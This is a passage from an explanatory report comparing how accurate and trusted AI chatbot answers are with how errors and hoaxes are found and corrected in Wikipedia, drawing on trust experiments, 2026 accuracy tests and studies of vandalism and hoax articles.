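| Results that participants saw | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Behavioural trust |
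|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| All four faces right | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Both Black faces wrong | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.39 |

People who thought the data were good therefore remained more willing to follow the program than people who thought the data were bad, even after watching it fail on both Black faces. The researchers suggest that these people may have taken the two failures for a fluke. If chatbot users react the same way, those who think highly of the training data may keep acting on a chatbot's answers after catching it in a mistake.

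It made no difference whether participants had watched a crowd worker label the faces or had labelled some themselves. This seems inconsistent with the distrust of crowd-written text in the Healthpedia experiment. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone can see whether a smiling face has the right label, whereas Healthpedia's readers couldn't easily check a claim about milk. A false date in an encyclopedia is also hard for readers to check.

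The experiment does not show what people assume about chatbots. Recognising a smile is a much narrower task than answering any question a user types, and chatbot users do not see a sample of the training data. Every participant saw either good or bad labels, so the experiment had no group whose ratings could show what people assume when they see no labels.

Greussing and colleagues tested whether people trust a chatbot less when warned that its data might be poor. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen between a user and a fictional chatbot called ChatAI. One group also saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and pointing out possible problems with quality. If people normally assume that training data are sound, this warning should have lowered their trust. It had no significant effect on how trustworthy participants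 found the chatbot (p = .114) or how credible they found the information (p = .152). It slightly lowered their ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but the drop was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

Perhaps participants had never assumed that the data were good, so they learned nothing new from the disclaimer. It may also have been too general to change anyone's mind, as the researchers suggest, and the information about sunscreen was correct and fairly uncontroversial. Fifty-five percent of participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in the disclaimer, but leaving them out didn't change the result. The experiment had a 92 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed a much smaller one.

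The researchers also asked participants which sources they thought AI answers were based on. The article doesn't report the replies, which would be close to the missing evidence on what people assume about AI training.

In a second experiment, in February 2024, 1,059 people read the same information from either ChatAI or a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, they rated the scientist higher than the chatbot for both trustworthiness (5.64 to 5.11) and credibility (5.38 to 4.96). The researchers had predicted the opposite, based on the machine heuristic. But participants thought the scientist was more objective than the chatbot, and once the researchers accounted for this, the difference in credibility disappeared. People who imagined a machine working from neutral, well-chosen data should have rated the chatbot as more objective.

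Trust in AI seems to depend more on other attitudes than on beliefs about training data. In the German disclaimer experiment, trust in ChatAI depended far more on what people already thought of chatbots than on the disclaimer. Kelley and colleagues found that Americans who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results highly, compared with those who considered it useless. People very familiar with the technology had only about 2.3 times the odds of those unfamiliar with it. Correcting people's ideas about training might therefore change their trust less than the over-trust view suggests.

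### What developers do with training data and what they disclose

Developers select their training data, but mostly not by checking facts. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of today's models, describes the selection in unusual detail. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, or a little over 1 percent. A program scored web pages by how closely they resembled text that OpenAI considered good, including Wikipedia, and a further step removed near-duplicates. A page that gave the wrong year for the Kelmouth bridge in good encyclopedic prose would probably have scored well enough to be kept, while a correct but badly written page might have been rejected.

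People can check only a small part of a model's training text because there is so much of it. GPT-6 Astra's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 57,000 years to read it all once. Software, including other language models, could do some of the checking, but outsiders can't tell how much of this happens or how well it works.

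Users who imagine that people work behind a chatbot are partly right, because human raters influence the later stages of training, though they may not look up the facts in an answer. Some companies also pay for text, for example through the Wikimedia Foundation's data services. A licence gives a company the right to use a text, or a more convenient supply of it, but does not make the text more accurate. Licensed text may still be better data if the publisher employs fact-checkers.

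The public summaries of training data that EU law now requires reveal little about fact-checking. On the European Commission's form, developers state which kinds of source they used, including scraped websites, licensed data, users' data and synthetic text, and how they dealt with copyright and illegal content, but not whether anyone checked the facts. The categories in their summaries are also too broad to show this. "Reference materials", for example, could mean an encyclopedia with paid editors or a website that copied an old version of Wikipedia. Someone trying to plant a falsehood in the training data would also learn little from the summaries about whether a filter was likely to stop it.

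People who realise that there is no vetted database can make the opposite mistake and assume that a model's answers are an average of everything online. Lin lists "the average of the internet" among common misconceptions about language models, because the prompt and the product's settings affect which of a model's many patterns appear in its answer. Filtering and later training also move the answers away from an average. A model can still be right about most well-known dates, even though nobody checked them, because they are correct in most of the text it learned from.

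## How accurate AI answers are, and how often people check them

Trusting a source is a mistake only when it is less accurate than people think. Someone who accepts every answer from a source that is right 99 times in 100 will rarely go wrong, and checking every answer would waste a lot of time. But if a chatbot is wrong one time in ten, people need a way to tell which answers to doubt, and they need to check those.

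### Error rates in 2026

The AI start-up Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of search results, for the New York Times. It put 4,326 questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times article, 85 percent of the Overviews were accurate in October and 91 percent in February.

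Oumi also checked whether the web pages an Overview linked to fully supported its answer. The pages did not fully support 37 percent of the accurate answers in October and 56 percent in February. The table combines these figures with the accuracy rates.

| Answer | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the links fully support it | 54% | 40% |
| Right, but the links don't fully support it | 31% | 51% |
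| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

The Overviews became more accurate but harder to check. In February, opening the links would have fully confirmed a right answer in about 40 percent of cases, down from 54 percent four months earlier.

One of the wrong answers closely resembles the invented example of the Kelmouth bridge. Google's Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages the Overview linked to, a Facebook post gave no date, a travel blog was inexact, and the Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987. Wikipedia was therefore wrong too, but a reader of the article could notice that the two years conflict, while the Overview gave only 1987.

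The 9 percent error rate probably doesn't apply to everyday searches. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI built from short factual questions that an earlier model, GPT-4, tended to get wrong. Google objects that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi also used AI to grade the answers, which can add mistakes. The article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is therefore unreliable. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is about 51 million, but many searches produce no Overview and many aren't factual questions.

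Access to a search engine seems to prevent many AI errors. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time without search, and the company says that AI Overviews, which use search results, are more accurate.

Chatbots that search the web can now also answer most questions about the day's news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day stories in six regional BBC News services and put each one to all six chatbots. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6 percent right. Together, the six gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600, or about 12 percent.

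Multiple-choice tests overstate the chatbots' accuracy, since real users don't supply the right answer among the options. When the researchers let the chatbots answer freely, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. The chatbots were also least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79.3 percent, compared with 88.9 to 91.3 percent in the other languages. The usual cause was a failure to find the right article. In about a third of the errors, the chatbot answered from a different source on a similar subject. For example, the BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent as the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, but a chatbot answered 10 percent after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent.

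Chatbots do much worse on questions that contain a mistake. The researchers added a single false detail to some of the American and Canadian questions, as a user might by misremembering a name. Four leading models had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 scored 19 percent. Models didn't always answer correctly even when they pointed out the false detail. Gemini 3 Pro noticed 80 percent of the false details but answered only 55 percent of these questions correctly. Someone who asks a chatbot about a falsehood they already believe is therefore less likely to get a correct answer than the scores on ordinary questions suggest.

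Error rates also differ widely between products. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI tools on practical questions about voting. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by NPR, 13.9 percent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 percent, the error could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

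Out-of-date answers are a common problem in Britain as well. The fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded repeated answers to 22 of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old rules as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, found that answers about government services varied so much in quality that it considered the models unreliable.

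Publishing a correction doesn't necessarily fix a chatbot's answers. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake images and false claims, before and after it published articles about those images and claims. A chatbot that searches the web could in principle have found those articles.

### The 45 percent figure for news answers

People often quote a much higher error rate from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

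Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31 percent of answers, while 20 percent had a problem with accuracy, according to BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025). An answer could get every fact right and still count towards the 45 percent because it credited the wrong outlet. Chatbots were already known to be poor at identifying sources. Earlier in 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI systems extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article. The systems answered more than 60 percent of these queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025).

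The chatbots were already improving. For the BBC's own questions, EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study to 37 percent in the EBU study. In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45 percent figure, which described the previous year's chatbots. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they also have a commercial reason to publicise the chatbots' failings.

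### Why it is hard to compare AI answers with Wikipedia

None of these studies shows whether AI answers are more or less accurate than Wikipedia, and no 2026 study appears to have had experts grade both on the same subjects. The Decoder similarly notes that the Oumi test didn't establish whether users would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs, the reviewers found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article compared with three. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. Britannica called the study flawed, partly because some reviewers had seen only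 extracts from its articles, but *Nature* stood by the results. Wikipedia's editors used the list of errors to correct their articles within weeks.

*Nature* counted errors per article, whereas Oumi counted wrong answers to individual questions. If an article makes 200 checkable statements and four are wrong, its error rate is 2 percent. This is lower than Google's 9 percent, but *Nature*'s experts reviewed ordinary science articles, while SimpleQA consists of obscure questions that an AI model had found difficult. Wikipedia might also have a high error rate on obscure subjects, which fewer editors watch.

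SimpleQA can't measure how often Wikipedia is wrong, because it uses Wikipedia as a source for most of the answers it treats as correct. AI answers also aren't independent of Wikipedia. In the Stanford test, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, and even for questions in Hindi they cited it more than any Hindi news outlet.

*The Decision to Verify* describes a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true, using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate on average, and the ChatGPT group was faster. But when ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people who relied on them became less accurate.

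### Whether people's confidence matches the accuracy

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured how far people's confidence in a model's answer differs from the model's own confidence. If a model gives a 60 percent probability to the answer that the Kelmouth bridge opened in 1878, and Owen thinks the answer is 85 percent likely to be right, they call the 25-point difference the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A person's confidence could be right on average even if they trusted the wrong answers as much as the right ones.

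Researchers showed people AI models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations the models had written, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express as much doubt as the models' probabilities implied, people's estimates became more accurate.

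This suggests that some of the excess trust comes from how chatbots word their answers, and that developers could reduce it. But the experiments used older models such as GPT-3.5. Confidence that was too high for GPT-3.5 might be about right for a more accurate model, so the size of the gap in 2026 is uncertain. The effect of length seems more likely to persist, because it doesn't depend on how accurate the model is.

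The BBC and Ipsos, the polling company, studied how people react once they learn that an answer is wrong. In May 2025 they surveyed 2,000 British people aged 16 to 75, and showed real AI-written news summaries with errors to 36 people in online workshops. Just over a third of the survey respondents trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and among those under 35, half did. One man in the workshops expected people to make mistakes but AI to be right "no matter what", a view very close to the machine heuristic.

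In the survey, 84 percent said a factual error would have a major effect on their trust in an AI summary, and 76 percent said the same of a sourcing error. These answers describe how people expect to react. In the workshops, some participants said they would be more careful but went back to skimming when a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar names. The poll also used response times to identify instinctive reactions. By this measure, 64 percent agreed that it is important to watch for errors in AI content, but 38 percent said they would question an AI summary.

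People blame AI companies and news organisations, as well as the AI itself, for AI errors. When BBC and Ipsos asked who was at fault for an error, 20 percent of respondents put a high degree of blame on the technology, 18 percent on the company that provides it and 13 percent on the news organisation named in the summary. On a separate question, 35 percent instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible. Workshop participants mostly blamed the AI for a simple slip such as a wrong date, but put more of the blame on the named source when the error changed the meaning of a story.

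Misplaced blame could make errors last longer. A reader who thinks the BBC got a fact wrong may complain to the BBC, which can't edit a chatbot's answer and may find nothing wrong with its own article. The BBC has an interest in showing that AI errors damage its reputation, but its figures also show that most people don't blame it for them.

### How many people check

The most direct evidence on cross-checking comes from a small group. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they looked for health information online, and only 63 had used a chatbot. Of these 63, 12 (19 percent) had cross-checked its answers and 30 (48 percent) had followed its advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

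These figures are uncertain because there were only 63 participants, and the researchers recruited them through Prolific rather than at random. Even if they had been a random sample of chatbot users, the share who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 30 percent, and the share who follow the advice from 36 to 60 percent.

People checked chatbots less than other sources, which fits the over-trust view, but they also followed them less, which fits the wariness view. Perhaps many people ask a chatbot out of curiosity and don't check because they don't plan to act. That can't be true of everyone in the survey, because 30 people followed the advice and only 12 checked it, so at least 18 followed it without checking.

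Records of what people click suggest that checking is rare. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. On Google pages with an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits and an ordinary search result in 8 percent. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15 percent. The summaries may not fully explain the difference, because Google tends to show them for questions, and people with simple questions may need to click less anyway. In a later Pew survey, 45 percent of American adults said they came across AI summaries often or extremely often.

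People say they click more than this. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9 percent used chatbots for news, so this is roughly four in nine of those users. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a lower figure of one in four ChatGPT users. Both figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may exaggerate a habit that sounds responsible. People who use chatbots for news are also unusually interested in news.

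Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Most people who click want more detail, although chatbot users were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify something. People can also check an answer without opening any of its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six questions with help from a chatbot that always gave links, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. The chatbot's links made up only 1 percent of the non-AI pages they opened. Those who checked nearly always ran their own searches, perhaps because the researchers put a search button next to the chatbot.

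Participants in this experiment checked far more than the people in Pew's study did. Eighty-two consulted at least one non-AI source for each of the six questions, 54 did so for some questions, and 63 never did. The experiment offered a small payment for accuracy and used software to record browsing, so participants probably checked much more than people do in everyday use.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended on the person and hardly at all on the question, and they were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Accepting the chatbot's answer helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The researchers made the chatbot wrong half the time. If it were right nine times in ten, the same trust would help much more often than it hurt.

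Checking ordinary web pages didn't make participants more accurate, while consulting another AI tool made them slightly more accurate. This isn't a reason to avoid search engines, because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict. They also took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a participant who searched could easily find the same mistake. Similarly, a reader who checked the Marley museum date on Wikipedia would have found some support for the wrong year.

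An error can be found even if very few people check. If 10,000 people see the same wrong date and 1 percent of them look it up, 100 people have a chance to notice. A Wikipedia reader who notices could then correct the date for everyone else, which a chatbot user could not do. Some of the 10,000 might also have received the right date from a chatbot, which would leave fewer people with a chance to catch the wrong one.

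### What makes people check or doubt an answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatty style makes people believe wrong answers, and whether a checking tool can undo this. The 477 participants, told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, each chose a question from a list and received a false answer, for example that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was and what help it offered with checking. Some participants had no way to check the answer. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, could click a button to verify it, or had to click the button before continuing.

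Participants believed the false answers more when the assistant was more conversational. The reason seems to be that conversation weakened the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines can't make subjective judgements. People could believe the chatbot without thinking that machines are more objective than people, as long as it stopped seeming like a machine with a machine's usual limits. This explanation fits chatbots better than the original machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more objective, which Sundar had expected a human-like interface to weaken.

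*The Decision to Verify* found a similar effect. Half its participants used a chatbot that included emojis and opened its answers with "Amazing question!". When the chatbot was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of people who used a neutral version (p = .030). But they weren't significantly more likely to get the question wrong (p = .347), so the evidence that a warm style does harm is weaker.

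In Liao and Sundar's experiment, the warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among participants who clicked a verification button. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that nearly half the participants verified the information when they had the option. That is encouraging compared with the 1 percent of visits in which Pew's participants opened a link in an AI summary, though people who believe they are testing a new product may try a button just to see what it does.

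People who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click the voluntary button, so clicking didn't necessarily lower their trust. This problem doesn't arise with the button everyone had to click. Every answer in the experiment was false, so any increase in doubt counted as an improvement. A good tool would lower belief in false answers but not in true ones, and the experiment couldn't test whether either button did this.

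Other evidence suggests that disclaimers and cited sources do little to make people check AI answers. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues showed 1,417 people in Germany AI-written answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. They varied the answers' topic, accuracy, disclaimers and cited sources, then asked people which answers they would verify. Neither disclaimers nor sources made people more likely to choose to verify an answer. Highly credible sources made them less likely to, even when they didn't particularly trust those sources. People mostly wanted to verify answers they already doubted.

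It is reasonable to check an answer less if it cites a good source, provided that the source supports the answer. In Oumi's test, the linked pages often didn't fully do so. A link to a respected site can then reassure people who would otherwise have found the error. The verification button may have worked better because it showed people the result of a check, instead of leaving them to open a link and read the page. The German study measured only what people said they would do, but the few clicks in Pew's data suggest that they check even less in practice.

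### Evidence that people do well without much checking

In the British study that compared chatbots with web search, people who used chatbots did not end up less well informed, although that might be expected if people believe chatbots easily and seldom check them. Among the 1,147 participants in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, research with either tool widened the gap between agreement with true statements and agreement with false ones by about 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 points. The 95 percent interval, from −0.09 to 0.13, rules out a large disadvantage for chatbots, but not one of up to about a third of the gain.

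In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a particular position or to support whatever the user already believed. People who used either version ended up no less well informed than those who used the ordinary one. Chatbot users finished their research slightly faster than people using search, in about 18 minutes on average compared with 20.

These results don't contradict Liao and Sundar's. Their assistant always gave a false answer, whereas the chatbots in the British study answered normally and were presumably right most of the time. People who believe nearly everything a chatbot tells them will learn a lot if most of it is true. Experiments with planted errors measure the harm an error does when it occurs, while the British study measured the combined effect of right and wrong answers.

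The researchers note that most of their chatbots couldn't search the web, so newer ones might do better. They also excluded models known for strong political bias, which might have done worse. Participants spent nearly 20 minutes on assigned research, much longer than most people would spend looking up when a bridge was built.

Studies of other tasks have had mixed results. *The Decision to Verify* describes one in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of several options. The ChatGPT users visited fewer websites but chose just as well. In another study, people who had access to AI while answering medical questions checked facts less and got more answers wrong than those without it. They probably missed some of the AI's mistakes because they checked less.

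## How errors and hoaxes are found in Wikipedia

Wikipedia checks edits in several ways, and each catches different errors. Edit filters come first. These are automatic rules that compare an edit with known patterns of abuse and can stop an editor from saving it. Bots such as ClueBot NG then undo crude vandalism that gets past the filters. According to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25: What the data tells us* (2026), approved bots made nearly 40 percent of all edits in 2024, though many of these edits only fixed links or updated statistics.

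Human patrollers come next, and they check new articles more strictly than additions to existing ones. Since November 2007, trusted editors on the English Wikipedia have reviewed each new article and marked it as legitimate or flagged it as suspicious. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) found in *Disinformation on the Web* that these editors reviewed 80 percent of new articles within an hour and 95 percent within a day. A changed date in an old article usually gets no such review, and many articles aren't on the watchlist of any attentive editor. An error that all these people miss stays until a reader knows better or is curious enough to check.

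### How quickly volunteers repair damage

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) measured how many times people view damaged text before somebody repairs it. They studied the English edition from September 2002 to October 2006. Nobody had kept a full record of page views for those years, so they estimated each article's traffic from spring 2007 server logs, scaling it back in line with the growth of the whole site. To find damage, they looked for edits that exactly restored an earlier version and whose summary mentioned vandalism or showed that an anti-vandalism tool had made the edit.

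The researchers found about 2.1 million incidents of damage. Editors and bots repaired 42 percent of them within one estimated view, so these had practically no effect on readers. But 11 percent lasted for more than 100 views, 0.75 percent for more than 1,000, and 0.06 percent, or 1,260 incidents, for more than 10,000. Over the whole period, about one page view in 270 showed a damaged article. The rate was rising fast, and by October 2006 it was about one in 150, although it had dropped from a peak that summer. The researchers suspected that new anti-vandalism bots had caused the drop, but they had only a few months of data.

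Three people judged 676 reverted versions by hand, and the automatic method picked out only 62 percent of those they considered damaged. Of the versions it did pick, 77 percent were damaged. Together these figures imply about a quarter more damage than the method counted (0.77 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 1.24). A bigger limitation is that the method could count only damage that somebody had already reverted. A false date still in an article in October 2006 was counted as sound text.

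Most of the damage was easy to see. In a sample of 308 incidents, 53 percent involved nonsense and 28 percent offensive text. But 20 percent involved misinformation, such as altered dates. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought this might be the most harmful kind, because people usually open an article to learn about a subject they don't know well. Even their judges, who were looking for damage and could research it, found misinformation hard to recognise. All three judges agreed on only 28 of the 62 incidents that at least two of them classed as misinformation. In one case, an editor changed the translation of the Japanese word *uchi* from "inside" to "house" in an article about social customs. Both translations are correct, but only "inside" makes sense in that article, and a reader would need to know Japanese well to notice.

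Heavy traffic doesn't guarantee a quick repair. On 30 January 2006 somebody deleted the entire text of the article "Message", which was the top Google result for that word when the researchers wrote their paper. The page stayed empty for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. People edited this article only about once every 19 days, so tens of thousands of people may have seen the blank page without an editor among them. In general, the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it.

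A repair can also be incomplete. In October 2005 a vandal replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with a claim that he was a college student and frequent liar. The next day somebody deleted the false text but forgot to put the introduction back, and the article went through five more versions before an editor did so in February.

These measurements are 20 years old and predate ClueBot NG, which was created in 2010. Editors and bots probably remove obscenities faster now, but there is less reason to think that they have become much quicker at finding a plausible wrong date.

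### How long hoax articles last

Kumar and colleagues studied a rarer kind of falsehood, whole articles about people, places or events that don't exist. They collected 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as possible hoaxes and deleted after discussion. For each article, they measured the time between the first patrol and the flag.

| Time since patrol | Share of hoaxes flagged |
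|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Nearly all the hoaxes that are caught are caught in the first hour. About 8 percent survived their first day, but those had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year. Patrollers may be catching the clumsy hoaxes and missing the convincing ones, which would explain this pattern. Once an article has passed patrol, nobody in particular is responsible for checking it again.

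Hoax articles that lasted at least a week had a median of three views a day. But 375 hoaxes received more than 1,000 views in total, and 24 received more than 10,000. Some also spread beyond Wikipedia. At least one nonfiction book listed "Jar'Edo Wens", an invented Aboriginal Australian god, as a real one before editors exposed the article in 2015. The article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, held "good article" status, which editors award for quality, for about five years.

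Kumar and colleagues tested how well ordinary readers spot hoaxes. They paired 64 long-lived hoaxes with 64 genuine articles in various combinations and asked people recruited online to pick the hoax in each pair from the text alone, without searching the web. People were right 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They tended to suspect articles that were short or had few links to other Wikipedia pages, so a hoaxer could fool them by writing more and adding links. The hoaxes that people found hardest to spot were typically about 2.7 times as long as the easiest ones. People also suspected some real articles, including a very short, awkwardly written one about a Philippine radio station.

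Kumar and colleagues trained a program that got 86 percent of the same pairs right. It could use information from outside the article, such as the creator's other edits and whether other articles had mentioned the subject before. When they restricted it to the article's appearance, it got 47 percent right, no better than guessing, partly because they had chosen pairs that looked alike. The best clues to a hoax were therefore in Wikipedia's public records, which any reader can open, though casual readers probably won't.

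The survival times make Wikipedia look better than it is, because they cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually found. When the researchers ran their program over Wikipedia's entire history, it found others, including an article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo. That article had lasted six years and 11 months. The study also leaves out false statements inside genuine articles, because Wikipedia has no standard way to tag a single fact as a hoax. One such error, the false date of the Kelmouth bridge, could easily last longer than a typical hoax article, since no patroller has to approve it and the rest of the page is true.

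### Three long-lived failures

On 26 May 2005 an anonymous editor created a short Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler, a former aide to Robert Kennedy. It claimed that people had briefly thought Seigenthaler was involved in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy, and that he had lived in the Soviet Union for 13 years. Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" in the article but left the false claims in place. A friend of Seigenthaler's, rather than anyone at Wikipedia, discovered the hoax in September and told him. A colleague of his replaced the text on 23 September, 120 days after the article appeared.

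The edit history helped to identify the author because it recorded an IP address, which Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, traced to a delivery company in Nashville. In December 2005 a manager there, Brian Chase, admitted that he had written the biography as a joke on a colleague. Tracing an editor this way would be harder today, since temporary account names now hide IP addresses. Administrators can also hide old versions of an article from public view, as one did with the false versions in October 2005 at Jimmy Wales's request. Two websites that copied Wikipedia kept showing the accusation for several more weeks.

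After the scandal, English Wikipedia stopped people without an account from creating articles and introduced stricter sourcing requirements for biographies of living people. These measures make the same hoax harder to create, but they couldn't have made the volunteer who fixed the spelling more sceptical of the next sentence.

The Croatian Wikipedia's failure was different because many people noticed it. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. The Wikimedia Foundation investigated and concluded that the group seemed to consist of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

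One of the worst articles in the Croatian Wikipedia was about Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls claimed by known Holocaust deniers the same weight as historians' figures.

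Other editors tried to correct such articles, but the administrators undid their changes and blocked or banned them. Editors also raised the matter on Meta-Wiki, where people from all the Wikimedia projects discuss common problems, and regional media covered it. In 2018 Balkan Insight published "How Croatian Wikipedia Made a Concentration Camp Disappear". The group stayed in control for about two more years, until volunteers got many of the administrators removed. The Foundation published its assessment in 2021, and The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, quoted the assessment's author on the "evident failure" of Meta-Wiki's complaints process.

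In this case, the delay between discovering the errors and correcting them mattered more than the delay before discovery. Anyone could see the false statements, and the edit history later let outsiders establish what the Jasenovac article had said and when. But corrections last only if the people with power over the site allow them to stand. Kharazian and colleagues asked why the Serbian edition, which faced similar pressures, largely avoided the same problem. Based on interviews with people in both communities, they propose that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because nationalists saw it as a valuable target, its early leaders were slow to open administrative positions to others, and its members relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. This explanation fits what happened, but two editions are too few to test it.

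The longest of the three deceptions was the work of one Chinese editor, known as Zhemao, who began adding invented details to articles on Chinese history in 2010 and turned to Russia in 2012. Over ten years she wrote more than 200 connected articles about medieval Russian history for the Chinese Wikipedia, many of them about wars and princes' quarrels that never took place. She couldn't read Russian, so she put Russian sources through translation software and made up whatever was missing. She also claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to support her own work. One of her articles, on the Soviet deportation of Chinese people, became a "featured article", and editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian. In early 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award.

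A novelist called Yifan exposed her in June 2022. While researching a book, he became interested in her article on an invented silver mine at Kashin, a real town. The article described the mine's soil and refining methods in detail. He noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had much shorter articles on these subjects, or none, and that a footnote about medieval mining led to a paper about modern automated mining. Russian speakers then told him that some of the cited pages and editions didn't exist.

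After Yifan published his findings, volunteers could review Zhemao's edits to more than 300 articles because the edit history linked every change to an account. They deleted most of her own articles within the month. The edit history had been public for a decade without exposing her. Editors had checked that her articles cited sources and didn't copy other people's text, but they had assumed in good faith that the obscure Russian-language books she cited said what she claimed.

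Wikipedia's openness let the people who found these hoaxes prove they were false, but it didn't prompt anyone to look. Seigenthaler's friend knew him, and Yifan was researching the mine for a novel. Both hoaxes might have lasted much longer if the two hadn't happened to read those pages.

### AI-written text in articles

Zhemao spent years producing her articles, using software for some of the text and inventing the rest. A chatbot can now produce a long, well-organised article with footnotes in minutes, and the person who pastes it into Wikipedia may not know that any of it is false. The German newcomer whom Wales described didn't know, but the faulty ISBNs made the problem easy for other editors to spot.

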